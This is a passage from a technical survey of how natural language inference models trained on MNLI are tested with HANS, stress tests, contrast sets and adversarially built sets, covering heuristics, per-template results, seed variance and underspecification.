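
share of "entailment" answers = (s + 100 − c) / 2

The overall figure alone hides most of what HANS measures, as some hypothetical models show.

| Model | Supporting (s) | Contradicting (c) | Overall | "Entailment" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
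| Always answers entailment | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Picks one of the three labels at random | 33 | 67 | 50 | 33 |
| Model A | 98 | 62 | 80 | 68 |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 |

A model that always answers entailment follows all three heuristics perfectly and scores 50%, the same as random guessing. Reporting s and c separately distinguishes that model from random guessing. Random guessing gives a c of 67%, because two of the three labels count as correct on contradicting pairs, so a c somewhat above 50% does not by itself show skill.

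Models A and B have the same overall accuracy but make different mistakes. Of every 40 errors A makes, 38 are false entailments, as the heuristics predict. B's errors are split equally between false entailments and false non-entailments, which suggests a general difficulty with the sentences. Even c is an average over different templates, so A's 62% could mean that it gets about 62% on all five contradicting templates of each heuristic, or that it solves three completely and gets 5% on the other two. Results by template distinguish a weakened heuristic from one with a few learned exceptions.

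A score also depends on whether the model has already seen the templates. HANS also includes 30,000 pairs for training. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) takes its prompt examples from these pairs, so its few-shot scores on HANS partly measure how well the model learns the templates.

### Editing existing pairs

Editing an existing pair lets researchers compare a model's answers before and after the change. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues first sorted 100 errors from a strong MNLI model by apparent cause. Misleading word overlap accounted for 29% and negation for 13%. They then built tests for the most common causes that a program could reproduce.

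The "distraction" tests join a statement that is always true to a premise or hypothesis, which leaves its meaning and the correct label unchanged. One version adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MNLI's development set, producing sentences such as "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true". If a model then switches its answer to contradiction, the added words, including "not", must be responsible. Other versions add "and true is true" once to the hypothesis, or five times to the premise to make it long.

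The version of the stress test with one addition to the hypothesis is called the word overlap test. McCoy and colleagues point out that the added words reduce the overlap between the sentences. The test therefore shows whether a little irrelevant text disturbs a model, whereas HANS shows whether a model relies too much on complete overlap.

The sentences are also odd, but annotators agreed with 91% of the labels on the word overlap test and 85% on the length test, about as often as on ordinary MNLI pairs. The additions therefore do not confuse people much, but a model may fail only because it has never seen such text. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) supports this explanation for the overlap and negation tests, where training on a few of the altered pairs removed the gap in performance.

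Other stress tests change the meaning. One replaces a word with its antonym, turning "I love the Cinderella story" into "I hate the Cinderella story". All these pairs are labelled contradiction, so a model that always gives that answer scores 100%. The label is not always right, because antonyms do not always exclude each other in context. At least two of three annotators accepted it for only 86 of 100 sampled pairs. Naik and colleagues also built an arithmetic test by altering the quantities in sentences from algebra problems. For example, if Tim has 350 pounds of cement, it follows that he has less than 750.

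In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) built a test set that isolates knowledge of word meanings. They took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short noun phrase. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar", while the premise "A couple drinking wine" neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis "A couple drinking champagne", so that pair is labelled neutral. The premise and hypothesis share most of their words whatever the label, so a model cannot use word overlap to tell the classes apart. Every replacement word also occurs in the training set, so unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain a model's errors.

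Automatically replacing words produces some nonsense, such as "Syria" for "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. To catch these cases, "Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences" discarded sentences in which the new word and its neighbour formed a pair that is rare in Wikipedia. Three crowdworkers then judged each remaining example.

In the test set built by Glockner and colleagues, 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions, so always answering "contradiction" scores 87.4%. They advise using the set only alongside a standard one. Many labels also depend on the assumption that the premise mentions everything important. For example, a man holding a saxophone could also be holding a guitar, so the two statements contradict each other only under that assumption. The crowdworkers agreed less about contradictions (Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect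 agreement) than about entailments (0.90).

People can make subtler edits than a program can. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that the experts who built a dataset make small changes to items from its test set, usually so that the correct label changes. Their examples come from tasks other than NLI. In one, a sentence correctly describes two similar chow dogs facing each other in a photograph, and replacing "two" with "three" or "chow dogs" with "cats" makes it false. The edited sentences have a different label from the original but share nearly all its words, and therefore nearly all its cues.

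Contrast sets are scored by consistency, which credits a model only if it labels every item in a group correctly. This is much stricter than accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, labels all four items in a group correctly only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. One person can produce 1,000 such items in about a week. However, the method depends on experts' judgement, and they may overlook a cue.

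In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers to revise SNLI pairs to fit a new label without unnecessary changes. One premise describes an older man with glasses who raises his eyebrows. The original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. One revision, "The man wears glasses", is entailed, and another, "The man wears bifocals", is neutral.

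In a separate task, workers revised the premise and left the hypothesis unchanged, as Srikanth and Rudinger later did by hand. The cues in the hypothesis remained informative, but they now tended to indicate the wrong label. A hypothesis-only classifier that scored 69.0% on the original pairs scored 15.4% on the revised ones, far below the 34.6% achieved by always choosing the most common label.

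The design explains this figure. Each hypothesis appears with two new premises, one for each label that the original pair did not have. If the classifier got the original pair right, it gets both new pairs wrong, because it gives the same answer every time. If it got the original wrong, it gets exactly one of the two right. With original accuracy a, its expected accuracy is therefore

(1 − a) / 2 = (1 − 0.690) / 2 = 15.5%

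which is almost exactly the measured value. In the revised pairs, then, the old cues point away from the correct label. They cancel out only when researchers score the original and revised pairs together, so that every hypothesis occurs once with each label.

Revising the hypothesis does not remove cues either. The same classifier scored 53.2% on pairs with revised hypotheses, probably because the workers again wrote sentences to fit a given label. "No" was among the words they most often inserted to turn an entailment into a contradiction. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) adds that workers who rely on a few simple edits change only some of the features that could alter a label, so a test built from their revisions covers only those features.

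### Selecting pairs that models get wrong

Researchers can also look for pairs that a particular model gets wrong, without naming a heuristic in advance. For ANLI, described in *Adversarial NLI*, human writers each received a short passage as the premise and a target label, and then wrote a hypothesis. The writer saw the model's probabilities and kept trying until the model gave a wrong answer, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people then checked the label, and the test set included only pairs that the model got wrong and whose label was confirmed. The researchers trained a stronger model for each new round.

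In one example, the passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The model predicted entailment, but the correct label is contradiction. One of the three people who checked the example chose neutral instead.

ANLI tests many kinds of inference, and a single pair can require several, so the dataset does not isolate any one weakness. In a sample of 500 development pairs per round, 58% on average required outside knowledge or additional facts, and 27% involved numbers. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, later labelled all three development sets by type of inference. These labels help describe a model's errors, but unlike templates and minimal edits, they do not try to hold everything else constant.

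Scores also depend on which model the writers tried to fool. The BERT model they attacked in the first round gets 0% on that round's test set because the set contains only pairs it got wrong, so the score does not measure BERT's ability. RoBERTa, trained on the same SNLI and MNLI data, gets 47.6%.

Filtering an existing dataset takes less work than writing new sentences. Gururangan and colleagues built a "hard" MNLI set this way, keeping the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier had labelled wrongly. These pairs are as natural as the rest of MNLI, but a model gains less on them by relying on cues in the hypothesis. *HypoNLI* (2020) selects a similar hard set using words and phrases associated with one label. In one example, the premise describes a bare-chested man squeezing through a toilet seat, and the hypothesis calls him "a gentleman with no chest hair". "No" suggests contradiction,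 but the gold label is entailment.

That label is doubtful, since a man without a shirt may well have chest hair. Filtering tends to keep such cases, because a pair with a wrong gold label can count as a classifier error. Filtering also creates new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mainly in neutral and entailed pairs and now predicts those labels. Some of the discarded pairs also test real knowledge, such as the fact that dogs are animals.

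Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a stronger filter, AFLite. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune an adversary model on a small part of the training data and use it to turn every pair into a vector.
2. Train many simple classifiers on these vectors, each on a random subset of the training pairs.
3. Remove the test pairs that most of the classifiers label correctly, along with the easiest training pairs.
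4. Repeat with the remaining pairs until few are easy enough to remove.

One study used 18 adversaries to filter four datasets, including MNLI. Stronger adversaries left harder pairs. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full MNLI development set, but none exceeded 45% on the pairs that remained after filtering with one of the strongest adversaries.

These harder sets were poor for comparing models. The ranking changed with the adversary, and a model almost always fell several places when the adversary came from the same pre-trained network. Some instability is expected, because small differences can reorder models that all score near chance. But MNLI's annotators also agreed least on the pairs left by strong adversaries, so a low score may reflect ambiguous or mistaken labels as well as weak inference. Phang and colleagues recommend testing many models and not judging a set's difficulty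 by the model that helped to build it.

### Why no set is free of every cue

HANS removes the link between complete overlap and the label. When a hypothesis uses only the premise's words, the pair is an entailment 50% of the time in HANS, compared with 89.2% in MNLI's training set. Overlap heuristics therefore solve exactly half of the HANS examples. Descriptions of curated sets sometimes wrongly suggest that heuristics are useless on them. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for instance, describes the HANS templates as producing examples that overlap heuristics cannot solve.

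Other rules can still work, such as predicting entailment whenever both sentences begin with the same noun. This rule is invalid because "The actor saw the judge who called the doctor" does not entail "The actor called the doctor". McCoy and colleagues print one version of each of the ten lexical overlap templates, and the rule gives the right answer on seven. It fails on the entailed and non-entailed passives and on one entailed template with a relative clause. If the rule also reverses its answer for passive premises, it is right on nine. A model trained on these templates could easily learn this rule, though one trained on MNLI may never have done so.

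A test set can contain cues to the label even if a hypothesis-only classifier fails on it. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* lists such a classifier at 48 to 50% on the three parts of HANS, which suggests that their hypotheses reveal little about the label. But *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows that this check can miss cues that depend on both sentences. In its example, each premise contains one code word and each hypothesis another. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis might mean entailment, while A with D means neutral and C with B means contradiction. Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so neither word alone predicts the label. A model that reads both sentences can predict every label from the code words without understanding the original text.

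SNLI contains a natural example of a shortcut that a hypothesis-only model misses. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the pairs it had previously failed. One of these pairs has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and a premise ending in "camera". The word "camera" alone doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but people in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras, and similar training pairs with that word are contradictions.

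A test writer can balance a set only against rules that someone has thought of, and Feng and colleagues argue that nobody could list all such rules. For the same reason, Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can show that a model fails to draw the right distinctions but cannot confirm that it succeeds. If a model's accuracy on HANS is near perfect on pairs that support the overlap heuristics and near zero on pairs that contradict them, that is good evidence that the model behaves as those heuristics predict. High accuracy on both kinds of pair rules out those heuristics for the constructions in the templates, but the model may still rely on a different shortcut.

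## Controlled tests of models trained on MultiNLI

In their original HANS experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, without any HANS pairs. All four had near-perfect accuracy on supporting pairs and near-zero accuracy on contradicting pairs. The first model, Decomposable Attention (DA), matches words in the hypothesis to similar words in the premise and ignores their order. ESIM reads each sentence word by word with a recurrent network. SPINN combines words into phrases by following a parse tree from a separate program. The fourth model, BERT-base, was then among the strongest on MNLI.

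| Model | MNLI test | Supporting: lexical overlap | Supporting: subsequence | Supporting: constituent | Contradicting: lexical overlap | Contradicting: subsequence | Contradicting: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Only three of the twelve scores on contradicting pairs are above 10%. Overall accuracy is between 50 and 55% for every model, but their answers are not random. BERT, for example, labels 93% of the pairs "entailment".

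A model can raise its score on contradicting pairs just by answering "entailment" less often. To allow for this, one can subtract the share of contradicting pairs that it calls entailment from the share of supporting pairs that it calls entailment:

d = s − (100 − c) = s + c − 100

A model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair has a d of zero, whichever answer it gives more often, and a perfect model has a d of 100. BERT has a d of about 9, and the other three models each have a d of about 1 or less.

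### BERT's scores by construction

BERT's average of 12% on contradicting pairs hides large differences between templates. The table compares supporting and contradicting pairs with similar grammar.

| Construction | Contradicting example | Supporting (s) | Contradicting (c) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 100 | 0 | 0 |
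| Joined nouns | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 77 | 39 | 16 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Clause under "if", "unless" or "because" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 100 | 49 | 49 |
| Clause outside it | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. → The doctors resigned. | 100 | 0 | 0 |
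| Clause under a verb | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | 99 | 22 | 21 |
| Clauses joined by "and" or "or" | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. → The athletes saw the author. | 100 | 1 | 1 |

A model that always followed the overlap heuristics would score zero on every template that contradicts them. BERT scored zero on swapped subjects and objects but not on every such template, so it must have learned some exceptions.

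The 39% on joined nouns overstates what BERT learned, because BERT also rejects 23% of the valid inferences from such sentences. The 49% on clauses under "if" or "unless" is better evidence of learning. BERT accepts every clause introduced by a word like "because" but rejects about half of those introduced by "if" or "unless", so it must respond to the introducing word. However, it always accepts the other clause of a conditional sentence, whereas a reader who understood "unless" would know that the doctors may not have resigned either. BERT seems to have learned only that the clause right after such a word need not be true.

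BERT did worse on the subsequence pairs than on the constituent pairs, although the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence templates may be harder, or that a model may adopt a broad rule and make exceptions to it.

### Difficulty and merged labels

HANS is hard for people too. The crowdworkers agreed with its labels 76% of the time, compared with the 92% that Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured for the same population on MNLI pairs. In a psycholinguistic experiment with sentences like those in some HANS templates, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin.

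However, people and models make different errors. The crowdworkers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, with a d of 52. BERT was more accurate than they were on supporting pairs (97%) and far less accurate on contradicting ones (12%). If BERT just found the sentences hard to process, it should have done badly on both. Difficulty may lower a model's scores, but it does not explain why nearly all the errors are false entailments. Faulty labels are also an unlikely cause, since the linguists accepted nearly all the labels.

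Merging neutral and contradiction does not explain the failures either. With the labels merged, a model is right on a contradicting pair if it predicts either one, so merging can only raise accuracy on the pairs where the models fail. McCoy and colleagues also retrained all four models on MNLI with the two labels merged, which made two thirds of the training labels non-entailment. BERT then scored 4%, 2% and 20% on the three kinds of contradicting pair, and no other model exceeded 14% on any of them.

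### Architecture or training data

DA's design explains some of its failures. It ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish a hypothesis that reorders the premise's words from an exact copy of the premise. The other three models receive word order. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to the training data, they scored at least 90% on every kind of contradicting pair, so their architectures can represent the difference.

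BERT had probably already learned the relevant grammar in pre-training. Goldberg (2019) found that the same pre-trained network was good at judging whether a verb agrees with its subject, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that fine-tuning on a much smaller corpus removed this ability. They think MNLI did not make clear how subjects and objects matter for inference.

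Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) partly tested that assumption in *Generalization in NLI*. They left the pre-trained weights unchanged and trained only small added modules called adapters. If ordinary fine-tuning had erased useful grammatical knowledge, adapters should have done better on HANS, but they did worse with all four encoders tested. BERT-large, for example, scored 57.2% with adapters and 72.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. Each adapter result comes from a single run, but none of the four suggests that lost knowledge is the problem.

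Giving models grammatical information directly does not help much either. In *Improving Natural Language Inference with a Pretrained Parser*, Pang, Lin and Smith (2019) fed a parser's internal vectors into the final classifier of several models. One was MT-DNN, a version of BERT with further training on nine language tasks. When MT-DNN was trained on MNLI, adding the vectors raised its accuracy on contradicting pairs from 53.1 to 58.3% for lexical overlap, from 2.8 to 3.8% for subsequences and from 3.8 to 5.2% for constituents.

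McCoy and colleagues saw one sign that architecture matters. SPINN beat DA and ESIM on contradicting subsequence and constituent pairs, which they took to mean that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics and that a tree-based model can use it. The scores support this only weakly. On subsequences, all three models have a d of 2, so SPINN scores higher only because it rejects entailment more often. On constituents, its d is 4, compared with 0 for DA and ESIM.

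Whether a model errs towards "entailment" or away from it can depend on both its training data and its architecture. Pang and colleagues also trained ESIM on SciTail, a corpus of about 27,000 pairs based on science exam questions. On HANS, this ESIM scored about 12% on supporting pairs and 91% on contradicting ones, the reverse of its behaviour after training on MNLI. But BERT trained on SciTail predicted "entailment" almost every time.

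### Stronger encoders on the same data

Changing the encoder makes a large difference to accuracy on HANS pairs that contradict the heuristics, which would not be expected if MNLI contained too little evidence for any model to overcome them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned the base versions of three encoders on MNLI, five times each. Average accuracy on these pairs was 9.6% for DistilBERT (a smaller relative of BERT), 32.4% for BERT and 50.1% for RoBERTa. All three scored at least 97% on pairs that support the heuristics, so even RoBERTa's errors were almost all false entailments. Delbari and Pilehvar argue that the encoders' internal vectors distinguish the two kinds of pair much better than the models' answers do.

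Bhargava and colleagues compared more encoders and trained them with two programs, the standard one from the Hugging Face library and their own. The table shows average accuracy on MNLI's development set and overall accuracy on HANS, where a model using only the overlap heuristics would score 50%.

| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | MNLI, standard program | HANS, standard program | HANS, own program |
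|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.3 | 80.0 | 82.1 |

Model size helps but is not the only factor. ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in all its layers, beats BERT-medium with about a quarter of the parameters. RoBERTa-base, which is similar to BERT-base in size and design but had more pre-training, scores 19 points higher with the standard training program. Changing the training program improves BERT-base by 15 points out of distribution but only 0.3 points on MNLI.

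Bhargava and colleagues also found that better generalisation required longer fine-tuning. They cite Tu and colleagues (2020), who attribute the benefit of longer training to the few HANS-like pairs in MNLI, which models learn late. Without those pairs, longer training did not help. MNLI therefore contains weak but usable evidence against the heuristics, and how much a model gains from it depends on its pre-training and fine-tuning.

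In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) found that moving from BERT-base to BERT-large raised accuracy from 30% to 90% on clauses under verbs like "said" and from 29% to 67% on subjects with a prepositional phrase, but only from 4% to 30% on contradicting passives. Both models scored at or near 0% on clauses joined by "or" and on the main clause of a conditional sentence. Chien and Kalita attribute the improvements to the larger model's extra layers, since both models had the same training data. Chance may account for part of the improvements, because results on HANS vary greatly between training runs. For example, Chien and Kalita's BERT-base scored 73% on swapped subjects and objects, while McCoy and colleagues' BERT-base scored 0%.

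### Results on the stress tests

The stress tests change MNLI pairs in other ways, such as adding "and true is true". The table combines three sets of results for models trained on MNLI. Naik and colleagues tested six models without BERT-style pre-training, and Delbari and Pilehvar tested base-size encoders. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo tested large pre-trained encoders, including XLNet, in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020).

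| Test | Six older models | DistilBERT | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | BERT-large | XLNet-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 63.5–74.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Length | 48.0–63.7 | 80.1 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| Spelling errors | 51.1–68.3 | – | – | – | 79.5 | 83.5 | 85.3 |
| Word overlap | 47.2–58.3 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 61.2 | 71.0 | 64.3 |
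| Negation | 39.5–52.4 | 54.6 | 56.0 | 57.1 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 59.0 |
| Antonyms | 6.3–36.4 | – | – | – | 64.6 | 74.7 | 63.9 |
| Numbers | 21.2–31.3 | 35.1 | 42.6 | 59.5 | 56.8 | 63.9 | 64.9 |

Pre-trained encoders lose little accuracy when the premise is longer or a word is misspelt, but the negation test lowers their scores by 27 to 31 points. Replacing DistilBERT with RoBERTa-base, a better encoder, raises accuracy by 40 points on contradicting HANS pairs but by only 2.5 on the negation test, so the two failures probably have different causes.

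The older models' errors were often consistent with a reliance on word overlap. On the antonym test, where the two sentences differ by one word, false entailments made up 86% of errors on average. On the number test, they made up 78% of the errors shared by two models. When added text reduced the overlap, the models answered "neutral" more often. This was also true on the negation test, where false contradictions did not become more common. The test therefore showed little effect of negation itself on these models, and Naik and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy mainly to the reduced overlap.

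Overlap explains the newer encoders' errors less well. Aspillaga and colleagues report that 93% of BERT's errors on the negation test were entailments it labelled neutral, as expected when overlap is reduced, but 85% of RoBERTa's were neutral pairs it labelled entailment. They also added "and true is true" to the hypothesis up to five times. XLNet lost about 20% of its accuracy after one addition, but its score returned almost to normal with further additions, even though each one reduced overlap further.

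Bhargava and colleagues found another exception. They inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced characters in MNLI training pairs on which BERT and RoBERTa had low confidence. These edits reduced exact word matches, yet accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailed pairs and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions. When the models are unsure, they may tend to predict entailment even if the sentences share fewer words.

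### Single-word replacements and agreement between test sets

None of the models that Glockner and colleagues tested on their word-replacement pairs was trained on MNLI alone. ESIM scored 65.6% when trained on SNLI and 74.9% when trained on both SNLI and MNLI, while estimated human accuracy is 94.1%. The SNLI-trained ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right but only 21.0% of the pairs that swap ordinals such as "fifth" and "16th". It too often predicted entailment for similar sentences, as models also did on HANS.

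ESIM had learned many of these contradictions as individual word pairs. Its accuracy was 40.2% when the two words had never appeared on opposite sides of a contradiction in training, and 98.5% when they had at least 100 times. Naik and colleagues saw a similar pattern with antonyms. Of the antonym pairs that both the best and the worst model on their antonym test recognised, 90% had appeared in training contradictions, compared with 57% of the pairs that both models missed.

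Pre-training largely removed this weakness. Chien and Kalita's MNLI-trained BERT-base scored 92.2% on Glockner and colleagues' set and BERT-large 94.2%, about the human level. Most pairs in that set are contradictions, so a model could score well overall by favouring that label. Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference*, checked accuracy by label for a BERT trained on SNLI. It labelled 98% of the entailments and 93% of the contradictions correctly, so it was not simply favouring one answer. They also found inconsistent gold labels. For example, replacing "tomatoes" with "carrots" in a list of a market seller's goods is labelled neutral, but replacing it with "pumpkins" is labelled a contradiction.

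The same models can therefore pass one curated test and fail another. The table gives Chien and Kalita's results for MNLI-trained models. The last column averages the models' scores over the fifteen contradicting HANS templates.

| Model | MNLI | Glockner and colleagues' set | Stress tests, average | HANS, contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 92.2 | 74.3 | 29.0 |
| MT-DNN-base | 84.2 | 92.9 | 73.7 | 31.7 |
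| BERT-large | 85.8 | 94.2 | 77.2 | 53.2 |
| MT-DNN-large | 86.7 | 94.8 | 77.1 | 47.4 |

The four models are within 4 points of each other on every set except HANS, where they differ by up to 24. Knowledge of which words exclude each other is not enough to identify who did what to whom. *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (2019) reports a similar split in a BERT trained on SNLI, which scored 94.3% on Glockner and colleagues' set but averaged only 46.1% on pairs designed to test logic.

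Model rankings on different test sets agree more than this contrast suggests. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained ten models on MNLI, three times each. They tested the models on HANS and on a set of word-meaning pairs drawn from Glockner and colleagues and from Naik and colleagues. The ten models' average scores on the two sets correlate at about 0.84, largely because pre-trained encoders beat older models on both, although Liu, Zheng and colleagues describe the correlation as low. Accuracy still differs widely between the sets. BERT-base scored 85.6% on the word-meaning pairs but 63.8% on HANS, only 14 points more than a model using the overlap heuristics alone would score.

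## Repeated training runs and multiple test sets: how stable the result is

The original HANS experiment tested one trained copy of BERT. Because fine-tuning involves random choices, running the same program on the same data again produces a different network. A low score from one run may reflect the architecture and the data, or only the random choices made in that run.

### One hundred copies of BERT

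To separate these possibilities, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. All the copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training pairs and the random starting values of the small added classifier.

On MNLI's matched development set, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8%. The copies tended to make the same mistakes. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs, whereas two models with 84% accuracy and independent errors would agree on at most about 73%. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all were wrong on 526. Some of those 526 have doubtful gold labels. Others have high word overlap between premise and hypothesis. In one of these, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names.

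The same copies differed widely on HANS. Their accuracy on contradicting pairs ranged from 5 to 55% for lexical overlap, with a mean of 28%, from 1 to 14% for subsequence, and from 3 to 24% for constituent. Every copy scored at least 93% on supporting pairs for each heuristic, so all of them favoured entailment, but to very different degrees. The table shows the spread for some contradicting constructions, with the single BERT from the original experiment for comparison.

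| Contradicting construction | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation | Original BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 | 0 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 | 25 |
| Joined nouns | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 | 39 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clause under "if" or "unless" | 14 | 70 | 41 | 12 | 49 |
| Clause outside it | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clause under a verb | 2 | 42 | 17 | 8 | 22 |
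| Clauses joined by "or" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The original BERT falls within the range on every row, but its 0% on swapped subjects and objects misleadingly suggested that BERT trained on MNLI cannot use word order to tell who did what. Another copy got two thirds of these pairs right. The near-zero scores on passives are much more reliable evidence, because all 100 copies failed on them.

Chance in fine-tuning does not explain every disagreement between published results. Chien and Kalita report 73% on swapped subjects and objects, higher than any of the 100 copies scored. A difference in the training program may have contributed to this gap, as it did in the comparison by Bhargava and colleagues.

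MNLI's size probably helps keep scores on its own test data steady. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, on the small entailment dataset RTE over five random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). No seed was consistently better across tasks.

### How equal accuracy leaves the rule open

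MNLI accuracy barely distinguishes the 100 copies because MNLI contains so few exceptions to the lexical overlap heuristic. If exceptions are as rare in the development set as in the training set, the development set contains only six or seven. Getting all of them wrong instead of right would lower a copy's accuracy by only 0.07 points, while the copies differ by up to 1.2 points overall. The training loss is almost as uninformative, because the exceptions contribute so little to it.

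D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give a general account of this situation. They define the risk of a predictor f as its expected loss on examples drawn from the training distribution P:

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with nearly the same low risk. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions and gives no reason to choose x = 3 over x = 8. Training still returns only one predictor, and which one can depend on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, even if some of the available predictors would also work well on other data.

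D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a structural conflict, in which the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use a misleading cue. One example is a skin cancer classifier that relies on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carry information that the rest of the image may lack. Every well-trained copy of the classifier should therefore use them and fail in the same way when they are absent, whereas copies of an underspecified model should disagree with each other.

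On HANS, accuracy on swapped subjects and objects varies widely between copies of the model, which is consistent with underspecification. All the copies fail on passives, so the cause must be something they share, such as the pre-trained weights or a lack of relevant pairs in MNLI.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that results would vary even more if BERT's pre-training were also repeated. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT-large five times on the same text with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version on MNLI 20 times. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on matched MNLI data, but their scores varied much more on HANS and on most of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues.

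To find out whether the pre-training seed mattered, they compared the variance between the five groups with the variance within them. The resulting F statistic should be close to 1 if pre-training makes no difference. It was 4.95 for HANS and 25.1 for the matched spelling test. With 20 models in each group, a rough estimate of the share of variance due to pre-training is

share = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + 20)

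Differences between pre-training runs account for about 16% of the variation on HANS and 55% on the spelling test. These estimates are imprecise because there were only five pre-training runs, but they suggest that most of the variation on HANS arises during fine-tuning, whereas tolerance of misspellings depends heavily on the pre-trained network.

MNLI accuracy barely predicted which of these models would do well on HANS. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27. The correlation between MNLI accuracy and scores on the spelling tests was about 0.4, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score would help a little with misspelt text.

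### Separate regions of the loss surface

McCoy and colleagues propose that results vary between runs because the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of all the network's weights, has many local minima. Training moves downhill on this surface and can settle at a local minimum, where every small step leads uphill, so two runs may end in different places with equally low loss.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested a version of this idea on the same 100 BERT models. They took the weights of two models, θ_A and θ_B, and computed mixtures of them:

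θ_α = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

Each value of α gives a new network on the straight line between the two models. The models lie in the same basin if the loss on MNLI stays low along the line, and a barrier separates them if it rises in the middle. Juneja and colleagues first compared the five models that did best on contradicting lexical overlap pairs with the five that did worst. The good models connected well to each other, and so did the bad ones, but lines from a good model to a bad one tended to cross a barrier.

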